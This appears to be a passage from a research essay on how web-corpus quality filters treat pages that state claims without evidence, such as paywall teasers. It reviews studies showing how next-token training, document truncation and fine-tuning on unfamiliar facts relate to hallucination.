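The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained to predict the ratings a Llama model gave sample pages for educational value on a single scale. Developers then choose how high a page must score to be kept. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report describes one version with 1.3 trillion tokens of "very high educational content" and a less strict one with 5.4 trillion. How much claim-only text remains after filtering therefore depends on the cut-off, and the shares in the tables above apply to only one cut-off.

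Much of the filter's effect is to change the mix of topics. In tests by Wettig and colleagues, it raised science and technology from 4.1% of tokens to 15.8% and health from 6.5% to 14.3%, and cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. Celebrity gossip and product promotion mostly disappear, but a health page that tells readers which vitamin to take without giving a reason may still look educational.

DCLM-fasttext, by contrast, learned to tell examples of good text from other web text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier uses little more than single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so shuffling the sentences on a page would hardly change the page's score, even if it separated every claim from its evidence.

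Those examples probably explain why this filter increases the share of comment sections and question-and-answer forums (the forums rise from 0.8% of tokens to 2.6%) and reduces the share of product pages and press releases. A good answer on ExplainLikeImFive explains something clearly in everyday language, and it can do so without naming a source. A filter trained on such answers may therefore also favour pages that explain something over pages that only announce it, which would help, without favouring pages that cite sources.

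Counting pages by format captures FineWeb-Edu's effect better than DCLM-fasttext's. When Wettig and colleagues drew pages at random but matched the mix of topics and formats that each filter produces, they reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Most of DCLM-fasttext's gain comes from how it chooses among pages with the same topic and format. Among product pages, it might choose the better-supported ones or the more fluent ones, and we can't tell which from the counts.

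Developers judge filters mainly by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks, which gives them little reason to care about missing evidence. A model can do well on a multiple-choice test by knowing the answers, and a page can teach those without the evidence. Wettig and colleagues also predicted which mix of formats would most improve scores on two such tests. The predicted best mix for both tests together had almost no truncated pages or spam, but nearly doubled the share of listicles, to 5.7%. For MMLU alone, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, the best mix left truncated pages at 0.9%, the same as their share of the corpus. These predictions came from very small models and, the researchers warn, are sensitive to noise.

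### Labels for missing content and reasoning

Two of the twelve labels in Essential-Web are more relevant to the question than any format category. One of them, the missing-content label, marks text that is visibly incomplete. Its values include "Truncated Snippets" for cut-off text, "Click Here References" for pointers to absent content, and "Missing Referenced Data" for cases such as a page that contains "See Table 3" but no table. The last two describe the kind of damage text extraction does to evidence. Because the label is separate from format, it can also flag a news story or blog post that has lost part of its text.

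The missing-content label is, however, one of the less reliable in the set. Hojel and colleagues used a small model to label all 23.6 billion pages and compared its choices on a random sample with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement on this label was 0.48 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A larger Qwen model, which had produced the small model's training labels, reached 0.66. The scoring was also lenient, because each labeller could give a page two values and the researchers counted any overlap as agreement.

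A labeller can mark a page as incomplete only if its text shows that something is missing. After the C4 punctuation rule is applied, the four-day-week teaser has no ellipsis or broken sentence, so a labeller would have little reason to mark it as incomplete. A page that never had any evidence would also count as complete.

The other useful label, *reasoning depth*, runs from "No Reasoning", for pages that state facts without reasoning about them, to "Exceptional Reasoning", for pages such as proofs and original theories. Agreement on it was much higher, at 0.87, but this figure should be read with caution because two labellers would have agreed on 89% of the random sample by chance, which means that most pages receive the same one or two values.

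Those common values are probably the low ones. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) uses the same labels and adds one for how quickly a page goes out of date. Among highly time-sensitive pages, 88.9% of which are news or editorials, 6.3% contain intermediate or advanced reasoning. Even among completely evergreen pages, which are mostly reference and educational material, only 32.4% do.

The 6.3% is a measure of reasoning, so it doesn't show what share of news supports its claims with evidence. A court report that names the judge, quotes the ruling and gives the size of the fine supplies plenty of evidence but may involve no reasoning, while an essay can argue carefully from a premise that its author made up. The figures do suggest that a developer who filters for more reasoning will tend to remove news, including careful reporting.

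People also find reasoning hard to judge. Hojel and colleagues asked six people to label 1,150 documents for subject, format, reasoning depth and education level. Average agreement between pairs who labelled the same documents ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Each person agreed more with the two AI models in the comparison than with the other people. The researchers take this as support for using AI models as the reference. It could equally mean that the models share habits of judgement that people do not.

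### Incomplete and commercial pages in a high-quality tier

Idahl and colleagues tested whether pages with high quality scores are always good in other respects. Nemotron-CC uses several classifiers to sort its pages into five quality tiers. The researchers labelled 10,000 documents from each tier for 18 properties, including completeness, information density and *commercial bias*, the influence of commercial interests on a page's objectivity.

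Pages in higher tiers were, on average, better written and denser in information. But even the "high" tier contained pages that were heavily or purely marketing, had little information, or were incomplete ("fragments"). The definition of a fragment includes article excerpts, search-result snippets and text that stops mid-sentence, so it covers most paywall teasers. An incomplete page can evidently still get a high score for the text it does contain.

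Like the Essential-Web labels, the audit relies on a model's judgement. Idahl and colleagues compared their labelling model with another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,000 documents, and the largest version scored 0.779 on a combined measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. They acknowledge that the two models could share errors that a human check would reveal. They have released their labels for more than three billion documents, including 156 million from Nemotron-CC's high-quality portion, so other researchers can count the fragments and marketing pages in much larger samples.

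In a comparison of German corpora, the same labels showed about twelve times as much material with analytical reasoning in text from PDFs as in ordinary web text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb. Based on the model's labels, reviewers would rate 21.4% of the PDF text as excellent, compared with 2.4% of the web text. Common Crawl's size limit affects long PDFs most, so the crawl has been losing text from one of the sources where reasoning is most common. HPLT 3.0, a less heavily curated web corpus, had more fragments and damaged pages than FineWeb-2.

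Estimates for English may not hold for other languages. Idahl and colleagues compared text in six European languages that had all gone through the same FineWeb-2 process. Commercial bias and information density varied more between the languages than any other properties they examined, while educational value and reasoning were more uniform. They attribute the differences mainly to what people publish in each language, not to the processing.

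### Whether any filter tests for evidence

The filters described so far measure traits that often accompany evidence, but none checks whether a page supports its claims. Pages with high educational value tend to include explanations, and pages in academic formats tend to include data. An older method scores pages by how predictable their wording is to a model trained on Wikipedia, and as Idahl and colleagues note, fluent nonsense scores well. Some systems use a language model to rate a page's factuality, but a page can be entirely accurate without citing any evidence.

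One of the 18 properties in *propella-1* comes close to identifying whether a page gives evidence. A page counts as "analytical" if it develops arguments, evaluates evidence or presents findings. The labelling instructions also say that opinion pieces may cite evidence but put the viewpoint first, and they describe press releases as promotional announcements "framed as information". A developer could combine these labels to favour pages that discuss evidence and remove those that only promote. However, a page can count as analytical just for developing arguments, so an argument without evidence would pass.

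Hojel and colleagues use such labels to build a stricter filter for their medical dataset. It keeps academic, reference and educational pages, along with documentation and question-and-answer forums, and excludes truncated pages, spam, product pages, listicles and news. Pages must also be rated highly for technical correctness and show at least "basic" reasoning, which can mean a summary with minimal explanation. About 235 million of the 23.6 billion pages pass, or 1%, though much of that reduction comes from restricting the subject to medicine.

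Hojel and colleagues say their science and technology dataset selects for documents with reasoning, but the published rule removes only pages whose reasoning the model could not assess. A page labelled "No Reasoning" counts as assessed, so it passes. None of their eight published rule sets uses the missing-content label, so a reference article missing its data table can qualify for any of them if its other labels are good enough.

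In a direct test, a model would take each important claim on a page, look in the same text for a measurement, document, named source or argument, then judge whether that is enough to establish the claim as strongly as the page states it. This is far more work than giving each page a single score, and even Essential-Web's one-off labelling with a small model took about 90,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. A developer could reduce the work by testing a few thousand pages of each format by hand. This would also give a measured figure to replace the guess that half of the text in the broader formats is claim-only.

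Developers could avoid throwing out encyclopedias by using the result as a label instead of a filter. They could then keep statements given without evidence when they come from a reliable reference work and drop them when they come from a sales page.

### Pages that machines write or rewrite

The format counts come from a web that has since changed. Wettig and colleagues drew their corpus from a pool of Common Crawl snapshots that runs from 2013 to the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. The corpus therefore contains almost no chatbot-written pages, and it predates the rush by news sites to block AI crawlers. Pew Research Center has since examined how much of the web is written with AI, but that doesn't establish how many pages include evidence, since people also write empty product descriptions and a model's summary of a study can include the sample size and results.

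The DCLM-fasttext filter, however, gives higher scores to text that resembles GPT-4's answers, so it may score chatbot-written pages highly. On a recent crawl, it might let through more machine-written text than the shares above suggest. The format counts can't be used to check this because they don't record whether a person or a machine wrote a page.

Developers also rewrite web pages with language models before training on them. Idahl and colleagues cite the BeyondWeb project, which reports 7.7 times faster training from systematically rephrased documents. Hojel and colleagues compared mathematics datasets, including MegaMath Web Pro, for which a Llama model rewrote the best pages of an existing collection. It matched or beat every collection of unaltered web pages they tested. Gains like these make rewriting likely to spread.

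Rewriting a page could clarify its evidence or remove it. A model that tidies up a badly extracted page might reconnect a sentence to the table it refers to, if both are still in the text. A model that condenses a page might keep "the trial found that productivity rose" and drop the paragraph on how the researchers measured it. Some rewritten datasets turn pages into questions and answers, and a short answer can easily leave out the support, as in "Does a four-day week make staff more productive? Yes." In that case, the developer has turned a well-supported page into claim-only text.

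A rewriting model may also add material that the source lacks. If a developer asks it to turn the four-day-week teaser into a clear educational passage, it has only three claims and no results to work with. It could repeat the claims in a more authoritative style or supply a plausible explanation that the original researchers never gave. Either version might score higher on a quality filter than the teaser did. Idahl and colleagues suggest using labels like theirs to decide which documents to rephrase and which to discard. Discarding fragments would avoid this problem, though the group has not yet tested whether filtering with its labels improves a trained model.

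### What developers disclose

All of these figures come from open corpora. Hojel and colleagues observe that companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on, even when they release the models for download, and that disclosure is declining as datasets grow. Wettig and colleagues point out that even the open corpora FineWeb and DCLM came with no summary of their contents. The only format counts come from outside researchers.

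Meta's report on Llama 3 is an example of what companies disclose. According to Wettig and colleagues, it briefly mentions using a classifier to reduce over-represented types of web text. That step could have removed many of the product pages and listings, or very few, depending on which types Meta reduced and by how much.

The open figures are therefore a weak guide to the leading commercial models. A company might filter more strictly than FineWeb-Edu does, pay publishers for complete articles, or have a model rewrite most of its web text, and each of these would change the share of claim-only text by an amount that outsiders can't calculate. One method that Wettig and colleagues cite estimates the mix of a private corpus from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens, which reflect the letter sequences that were common in the data. It can separate broad kinds of text that use different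 vocabulary, such as computer code and English prose, but it could not tell a corpus of teasers from a corpus of the full articles, because the two use much the same words.

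## What next-token training learns from a claim without its support

Pretraining uses claim-only pages that pass filtering the same way it uses every other page. Training only improves the model's predictions of the next token, without checking whether a statement is true or whether the page supports it.

### Why the best predictor copies frequencies

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the *cross-entropy loss*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as an average over texts x from the training distribution p, where q(x) is the probability the model gives to x:

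L(q) = E[−log q(x)]

The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to text that then appeared. It can be split into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the model with the lowest possible loss makes each statement exactly as often as it appears in the training text.

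Take an invented corpus with 100 pages about a supplement. Ninety are teasers that say it works, and ten are reports of trials in which it did not. If the model puts probability q on "works", its average loss on that word is

L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9.

| Probability on "works" | Average loss (natural logarithm) |
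|---|---|
| 10% | 2.08 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.47 |

If the trials are right, a model that put 10% on "works" would be closer to the truth than one that put 90% on it. But its loss would be more than six times as high, so training would move it towards 90%.

Suppose 90% of the text on a question gives the same false answer, and a model learns to give that answer with 90% probability. The model is calibrated in the sense that Kalai and Vempala (2023) use for text generators in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, because statements it produces with a given probability appear in about that fraction of naturally occurring text. It is badly calibrated in the usual sense, which compares confidence with accuracy, because it is 90% confident in something false. The two kinds of calibration agree only on subjects where claims that appear in a given fraction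 of the text are true about that often.

Filtering changes the proportions but may not reverse them. Based on the format counts by Wettig and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps about 10% of the text on truncated pages and 54% of academic writing. At those rates, an average of 9 teasers and 5.4 trial reports would remain, and the best predictor would assign "works" a probability of 62.5%. Removing duplicates helps more if many of the teasers are copies of one syndicated story.

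The 90% is also an average over contexts. A good predictor will assign a high probability to "does not work" if the page opens with "In this double-blind trial", and to "works" after an excited headline. A chatbot's answer then depends on which pages the user's question most resembles, on post-training, and on whether models give less weight to unreliable sources.

### Whether true statements have an advantage

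The supplement example leaves out a possible advantage of true statements. A model might learn correct answers more easily than mistakes that appear equally often, because correct answers tend to follow from common rules, while mistakes are often haphazard.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the errors the problem generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% probability. Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes models look better than they are because the probability of error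 is spread over many mistakes.

When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When every error followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution, whose share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The correct solution's share was 55.6% against one false rule of a different kind, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

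The ninety supplement teasers all make the same mistake, so they are closer to the consistent rule than to random error. The comparison is loose, because a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem from the problem itself, whereas nothing in a supplement's name shows whether it works. But a web-scale model also trains on a lot of related medical text, some of which might count against the claim.

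Older evidence suggests that full-sized models repeat popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. The best GPT-3 set-up answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to "garbage in, garbage out", and note that post-training has since reduced them.

### What comes after the claim

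A model predicts each word only from the words before it, so a headline and opening sentences train it the same way whether they appear alone in a teaser or at the start of the full article. Newspapers put the main claim first, so even a complete article trains the model to state the claim before any evidence appears.

The text that follows the claim is different. In the four-day-week teaser, the unfinished sentence "The researchers measured productivity by…" is followed by "Subscribe to continue reading". If that page goes into training unfiltered, the model learns to predict a subscription notice where the evidence should begin. If a filter has deleted the notice and the broken sentence, the next token is the marker that developers put at the end of each document, and the model learns that a document can end right after its claim.

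Suppose 1,000 news texts open with a claim, and 300 of them are teasers that stop after three sentences while the other 700 go on to the evidence. A model that predicts these texts as well as possible will stop after the third sentence 30% of the time and continue with evidence 70% of the time. The teasers make the model less likely to continue with evidence, but they do not remove what it has learned from the 700 complete texts.

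Nothing in the training text marks a paywalled article's teaser as incomplete. The same end token follows a teaser and a complete short report. The loss includes a term for each token on the page but none for the paragraphs behind the paywall, so training does not penalize the model for failing to write them.

Losing evidence that comes *before* a claim does a different kind of damage. A scientific paper usually gives its results and then its conclusion, so training on it teaches the model to predict the conclusion from the results. If text extraction deletes the results table, the model has to predict "the treatment worked" from a page that no longer contains any reason to expect it.

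### When the evidence is on another page

When one page states a claim without its evidence, another page often includes it. A news story about a trial may be behind a paywall while the trial report, a university press release and a Wikipedia article are free. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, make this argument about facts lost when developers cut documents into pieces. A model can still learn a common fact from other, complete documents, but it may have no other chance to learn a rare one.

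They found some support for this in two sets of school science questions. Keeping documents whole raised accuracy on the harder set from 43.9% to 46.7% and made no significant difference on the easier one. In a count based on Wikipedia, 47% of the question-and-answer pairs in the harder set appeared together fewer than 100 times, compared with 35% in the easier set. The harder questions may also differ in other ways, such as how much reasoning they need.

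Ding and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model of missing context. Each sequence begins with a hidden coin toss, and each later symbol matches the toss with probability p, which is above one half. They compared a predictor trained on whole sequences with one trained on sequences with the toss removed. Even with unlimited data, the second predictor did worse, because it had never learned how the toss relates to the later symbols. The difference shrank as more symbols became visible, and shrank faster when p was high. Missing context therefore does little lasting harm if the text soon repeats the same information, and more harm if later text gives only weak evidence of it.

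Complete reports offset the effect of teasers on the facts a model learns more than on its habits. Ten complete trial reports can teach a model what the trials found, but the ninety teasers still affect how often it expects a health claim to come with a reason. Having the evidence somewhere in the corpus is also not enough to correct a false claim. In the supplement example, the corpus contains all ten trial reports, and the best predictor still gives "works" the higher probability.

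### Facts that appear only once

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model must produce some hallucinations even if every page in its training data is true. Their argument is about *arbitrary facts*, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It does not apply to systematic facts such as sums.

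Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, each containing one arbitrary fact, and 200 of those facts appear only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 20% of further documents from the same source would contain a fact found in none of the 1,000. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. Far more of these statements are false than true. For example, a statement about what someone ate for lunch can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. The model cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

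With n training documents, the simplest form of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. C is the model's calibration error, measured against how often statements appear in text. F/H is the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. If there are a million documents, M is 20%, C is 2% and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for each fact, the model must hallucinate in at least 17% of the statements it generates.

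The proof relies on strong assumptions. Documents come independently from an unchanging source, each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. After training, every statement absent from the corpus must be equally likely to be true and must have the same expected probability of appearing. Kalai and Vempala relax these last two conditions in several ways, though this has drawbacks. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without the condition on expected probability, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out.

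Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples, s the fraction of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and W the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If a model trained on a billion examples, and a fifth of the birthday examples were the only one for that person, its error rate would be at least 18.9% minus δ. Here δ measures miscalibration, as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to answers it rates above a fixed threshold and the total that the training text gives to those same answers. If the two totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would lower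 the loss, so ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. The bound is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s, which is one-fifth in this example.

Both bounds depend on how many times a fact appears, not on whether evidence accompanies it. A carefully documented measurement that appears in a single report is therefore a source of this kind of error, while a supplement claim repeated on 90 teasers is not. The bounds also assume that the training data is true, so they do not cover the supplement example, where the model learns a falsehood by copying it.

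Paywalls can still change how often a fact appears in the corpus. If a press release and a news article both give a survey's sample size, but a paywall keeps all but the article's teaser out of the corpus, the figure appears once instead of twice. If only the article gave the figure, it doesn't appear at all. The theory alone does not show whether paywalls raise or lower the hallucination rate overall.

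*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight in training to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse. The examples were true, however, and giving extra weight to a false claim would presumably make a model more certain of it.

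Rare facts and limited memory can both cause errors in ideal conditions. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that for random facts, even with perfect data and optimal training, a model with limited memory makes the best use of it by giving high confidence to some false statements. A confident falsehood is therefore weak evidence that a model has trained on unsupported claims.

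### Summaries that go beyond the article

Three sets of experiments examine what happens when a model is trained to produce text containing information it could not get from its input or earlier training. None used paywall teasers, and they resemble teasers in different ways.

XSum is a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each of which opens with a one-sentence summary. The dataset separates that sentence from the article, and the model has to write it from the remaining text. Journalists often put details in the first sentence that they do not repeat. In those cases, the model must learn to produce details that its input lacks.

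In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators check summaries of 500 XSum articles. For each article, the annotators read the journalist's one-sentence summary and the summaries generated by four models trained on XSum. The paper's table counts a summary if all three annotators marked at least one error of the same kind in it.

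| Source of summary | Misstates the article | Adds unsupported detail | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

The models added unsupported details nearly as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' details were true, since reporters know more about a story than one article contains, but more than 90% of the hallucinations from BertS2S, the model that did best, were wrong. In one example, PtGen turned Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The models had apparently learned that an opening sentence contains specific names and dates, but lacked the knowledge to get them right.

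The similar rates suggest that the models learned to make unsupported claims from their target summaries, but the study does not prove it, because it had no comparison model trained only on summaries that the articles fully supported. The models also misstated the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, so some of their errors had another cause. Pretraining raised the share of fully supported summaries from 20.7% for TranS2S to 26.9% for BertS2S, which had the same basic design but started from a pretrained model.

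Dziri, Milton and colleagues found a similar problem in conversation in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022). In standard datasets of dialogues meant to be based on a given source of knowledge, more than 60% of the human responses contained hallucinations, and models trained on these datasets hallucinated even more.

An XSum target resembles the visible part of a paywalled story, since both consist of a journalist's opening claim. But an XSum model is also given the body of the article, and learns that it may write things the body does not support. A model that trains on a teaser isn't given the body, so the experiment is better evidence about unfaithful summaries than about unsupported claims in general. Its models were also small by current standards and trained only for this task.

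### Documents cut up for training

Developers train language models on sequences of a fixed length. They usually join all the documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the result into equal pieces. Many documents that would fit in one sequence end up split across two, so the model cannot use the first part when it predicts the second.

Ding and colleagues give the example of an earthquake report followed by a summary. The report gives the time as Monday, 7 a.m., and the summary mentions "Monday morning". If the document is split between the two, the model is trained to write "Monday morning" without the text that supports it. They argue that a model trained on many such fragments will rely less on its context, even when the context is complete.

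Their alternative, *best-fit packing*, cuts only documents longer than a sequence. It sorts the resulting pieces from longest to shortest and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room for it. On a large web corpus, this needed only 0.0024% more sequences of 2,048 tokens than the usual method.

They then pretrained pairs of models that differed only in how the documents had been divided. The text models had 13 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, and the code models had 7 billion and trained on 300 billion. These are the results for sequences of 2,048 tokens:

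| Test | Usual method | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Questions where the passage contradicts well-known facts (NQ-Swap) | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| Faithfulness of news summaries (SummaC score) | 32.8% | 39.6% |
| Common-sense and knowledge questions without a passage, average | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| Programs that use an undefined name (MBPP; lower is better) | 9.5% | 4.0% |

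The gains were largest where the answer depends on the context, which fits the explanation. The 58.3% fall in undefined names is especially clear because software can detect that error reliably. Summaries of XSum articles were an exception and did not improve at this sequence length. At 8,192 tokens, where the usual method cuts fewer documents, the gain on SQuAD fell from 7.8 points to 2.4, although the average gain across all the reading tests was nearly the same.

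Ding and colleagues compared large models pretrained from scratch on the same text, which is closer than XSum to the experiment that would settle the question. Their results show that separating statements from their support can change a model's general behaviour. They did not measure how confident the models sounded, whether the models were calibrated or how they cited sources.

Splitting a document between training sequences produces one fragment without an ending and another without a beginning. The first resembles a teaser, but it has no end-of-document marker, so the model does not learn that the text stops there. The harm that Ding and colleagues describe comes from the second, where the model has to produce statements whose support is in another sequence. That fragment is more like a page that lost its results table during extraction than a page cut off by a paywall.

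Later work supports parts of the finding without repeating the full comparison. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) presents another method that reduces cutting during continued pretraining and includes a case study of a hallucination caused by cutting. In fine-tuning, *OpenThoughts* (2025) found mixed effects from packing short examples together. The paper suggests that another team may have seen worse results because its software split long examples. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using best-fit packing with sequences of 8,192 tokens, partly to reduce hallucinations.

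### Facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining can also train it to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of sample questions, and called a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of the same size with different proportions of unknown facts.

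The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm when training stopped at the point of best performance, but accuracy fell with longer training, as the model memorised them. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on new test questions fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. When all the examples were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on test questions that the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

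All of the training answers were correct, so false information cannot explain the result. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to answer without support from its existing knowledge. As evidence, they note that training on unknown facts of one type also reduced accuracy on questions of other types.

They also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training did not reduce that accuracy. Accuracy improved because the model answered fewer questions. It correctly answered about 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% without the replacement.

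In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions to see how it handles questions it cannot answer. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, in equal numbers, while the answers to the familiar ones were spread evenly over A to D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards half B and half C, a "blind guess" it had learned from the training examples it could not otherwise fit.

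Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar ones. It then gave that answer more often as the test questions became harder for it. When they instead attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model gave that answer about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. The model therefore learned when to express doubt only if the doubt in its training examples was attached to questions it couldn't answer.

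In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on previously learned facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only previously learned facts.

New facts seem to interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, some about things with realistic names, like a fictional city called Bergadena, and others about things with random codes for names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but even a million facts with random codes caused almost no forgetting. They therefore reject the idea that a copied answering habit is the main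 cause, because any set of unknown facts should then do similar damage.

These findings are compatible with Kang and colleagues' results. Kaplan and colleagues measured mistakes about facts the model had known, while Kang and colleagues measured guesses about facts it had never known. Interference can explain how a model forgets where Milan is, but not why it would choose B or C on an unfamiliar question. A copied habit explains that choice well.

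Other experiments suggest that the forgetting is real but avoidable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used invented biographies and models with up to 32 billion parameters, and found that adding a few known facts late in training reduced the effect. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving far from its own earlier predictions. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, to 2.6 points below where it started.

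Like a teaser, a bare answer to an unfamiliar question trains the model to assert something without giving it a reason. But Gekhman and colleagues saw harm only after many passes over the same examples, whereas pretraining usually includes a web page once or a few times. Early in pretraining, a model also knows almost nothing, so nearly every page is unfamiliar, including those with excellent evidence. None of these fine-tuning experiments compared bare answers with supported ones.

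Kang and colleagues' finding leads to a testable prediction. If pretraining works the same way, a base model should write about obscure subjects in the style of the web pages whose content it could not learn. Where those pages are mostly flat assertions, its guesses should be too. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model is unlikely to break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text contains no such retractions. Teasers contain none, but neither do most encyclopedia entries, so a test would have to separate the effect of missing evidence from that of a confident style.

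## Experiments that train models on clickbait, advertising and news

Several research groups have trained models on kinds of text that often state claims without evidence, such as clickbait tweets, advertisements and news. Training on such text tends to lower scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. But with clickbait, the drop is clear only when the model trains on nothing else, and training on opinion writing, which is full of assertions, leads to better scores than training on news. These kinds of text also differ from others in length, topic and style, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the effect comes from missing evidence.

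### Junk tweets

"Brain rot" is a popular name for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether something similar happens to language models. They took four post-trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and gave them *continued pretraining* (more next-token prediction) on text from a collection of a million public tweets. They then briefly trained each model on 5,000 instruction examples, because training on raw text tends to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions.

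The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first, M1, a junk tweet is short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined). The control tweets for M1 have more than 100 tokens and no engagement.

The second definition, M2, is based on content and style. GPT-4o-mini labelled a tweet as junk if it contained clickbait language, promotion, misinformation, or "exaggerated claims, or unsupported assertions", among other things. It labelled a tweet as high-quality if it gave well-sourced information or reasoned clearly. Three human annotators agreed with the labels 76% of the time. M2 matches claim-only text more closely than the first definition does, though a tweet could also count as junk for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as showing off a holiday.

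The junk and control sets each had 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on them for three passes. The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored after this training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when asked to write out its reasoning before answering. It scored 77.2% without any training on tweets.

| Share of junk in the tweets | M1 (engagement) | M2 (content and style) |
|---|---|---|
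| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

The score falls with every increase in junk under M1, but under M2 it falls only at the last step, from 80% junk to 100%. The first four M2 scores are effectively the same, because on a test of 1,172 questions a score can easily move by a point through chance. Making a fifth of the tweets high-quality was enough to prevent the loss under M2. In real training corpora, far more than a fifth of the text is something other than clickbait, so this result gives little reason to expect clickbait to damage a model's reasoning at its usual share of the text.

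The M2 effect also depends heavily on the Llama model. This table shows how much the same score changes between training on 0% and 100% junk.

| Model | M1, change in points | M2, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −14.9 | −8.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −4.5 | −2.6 |
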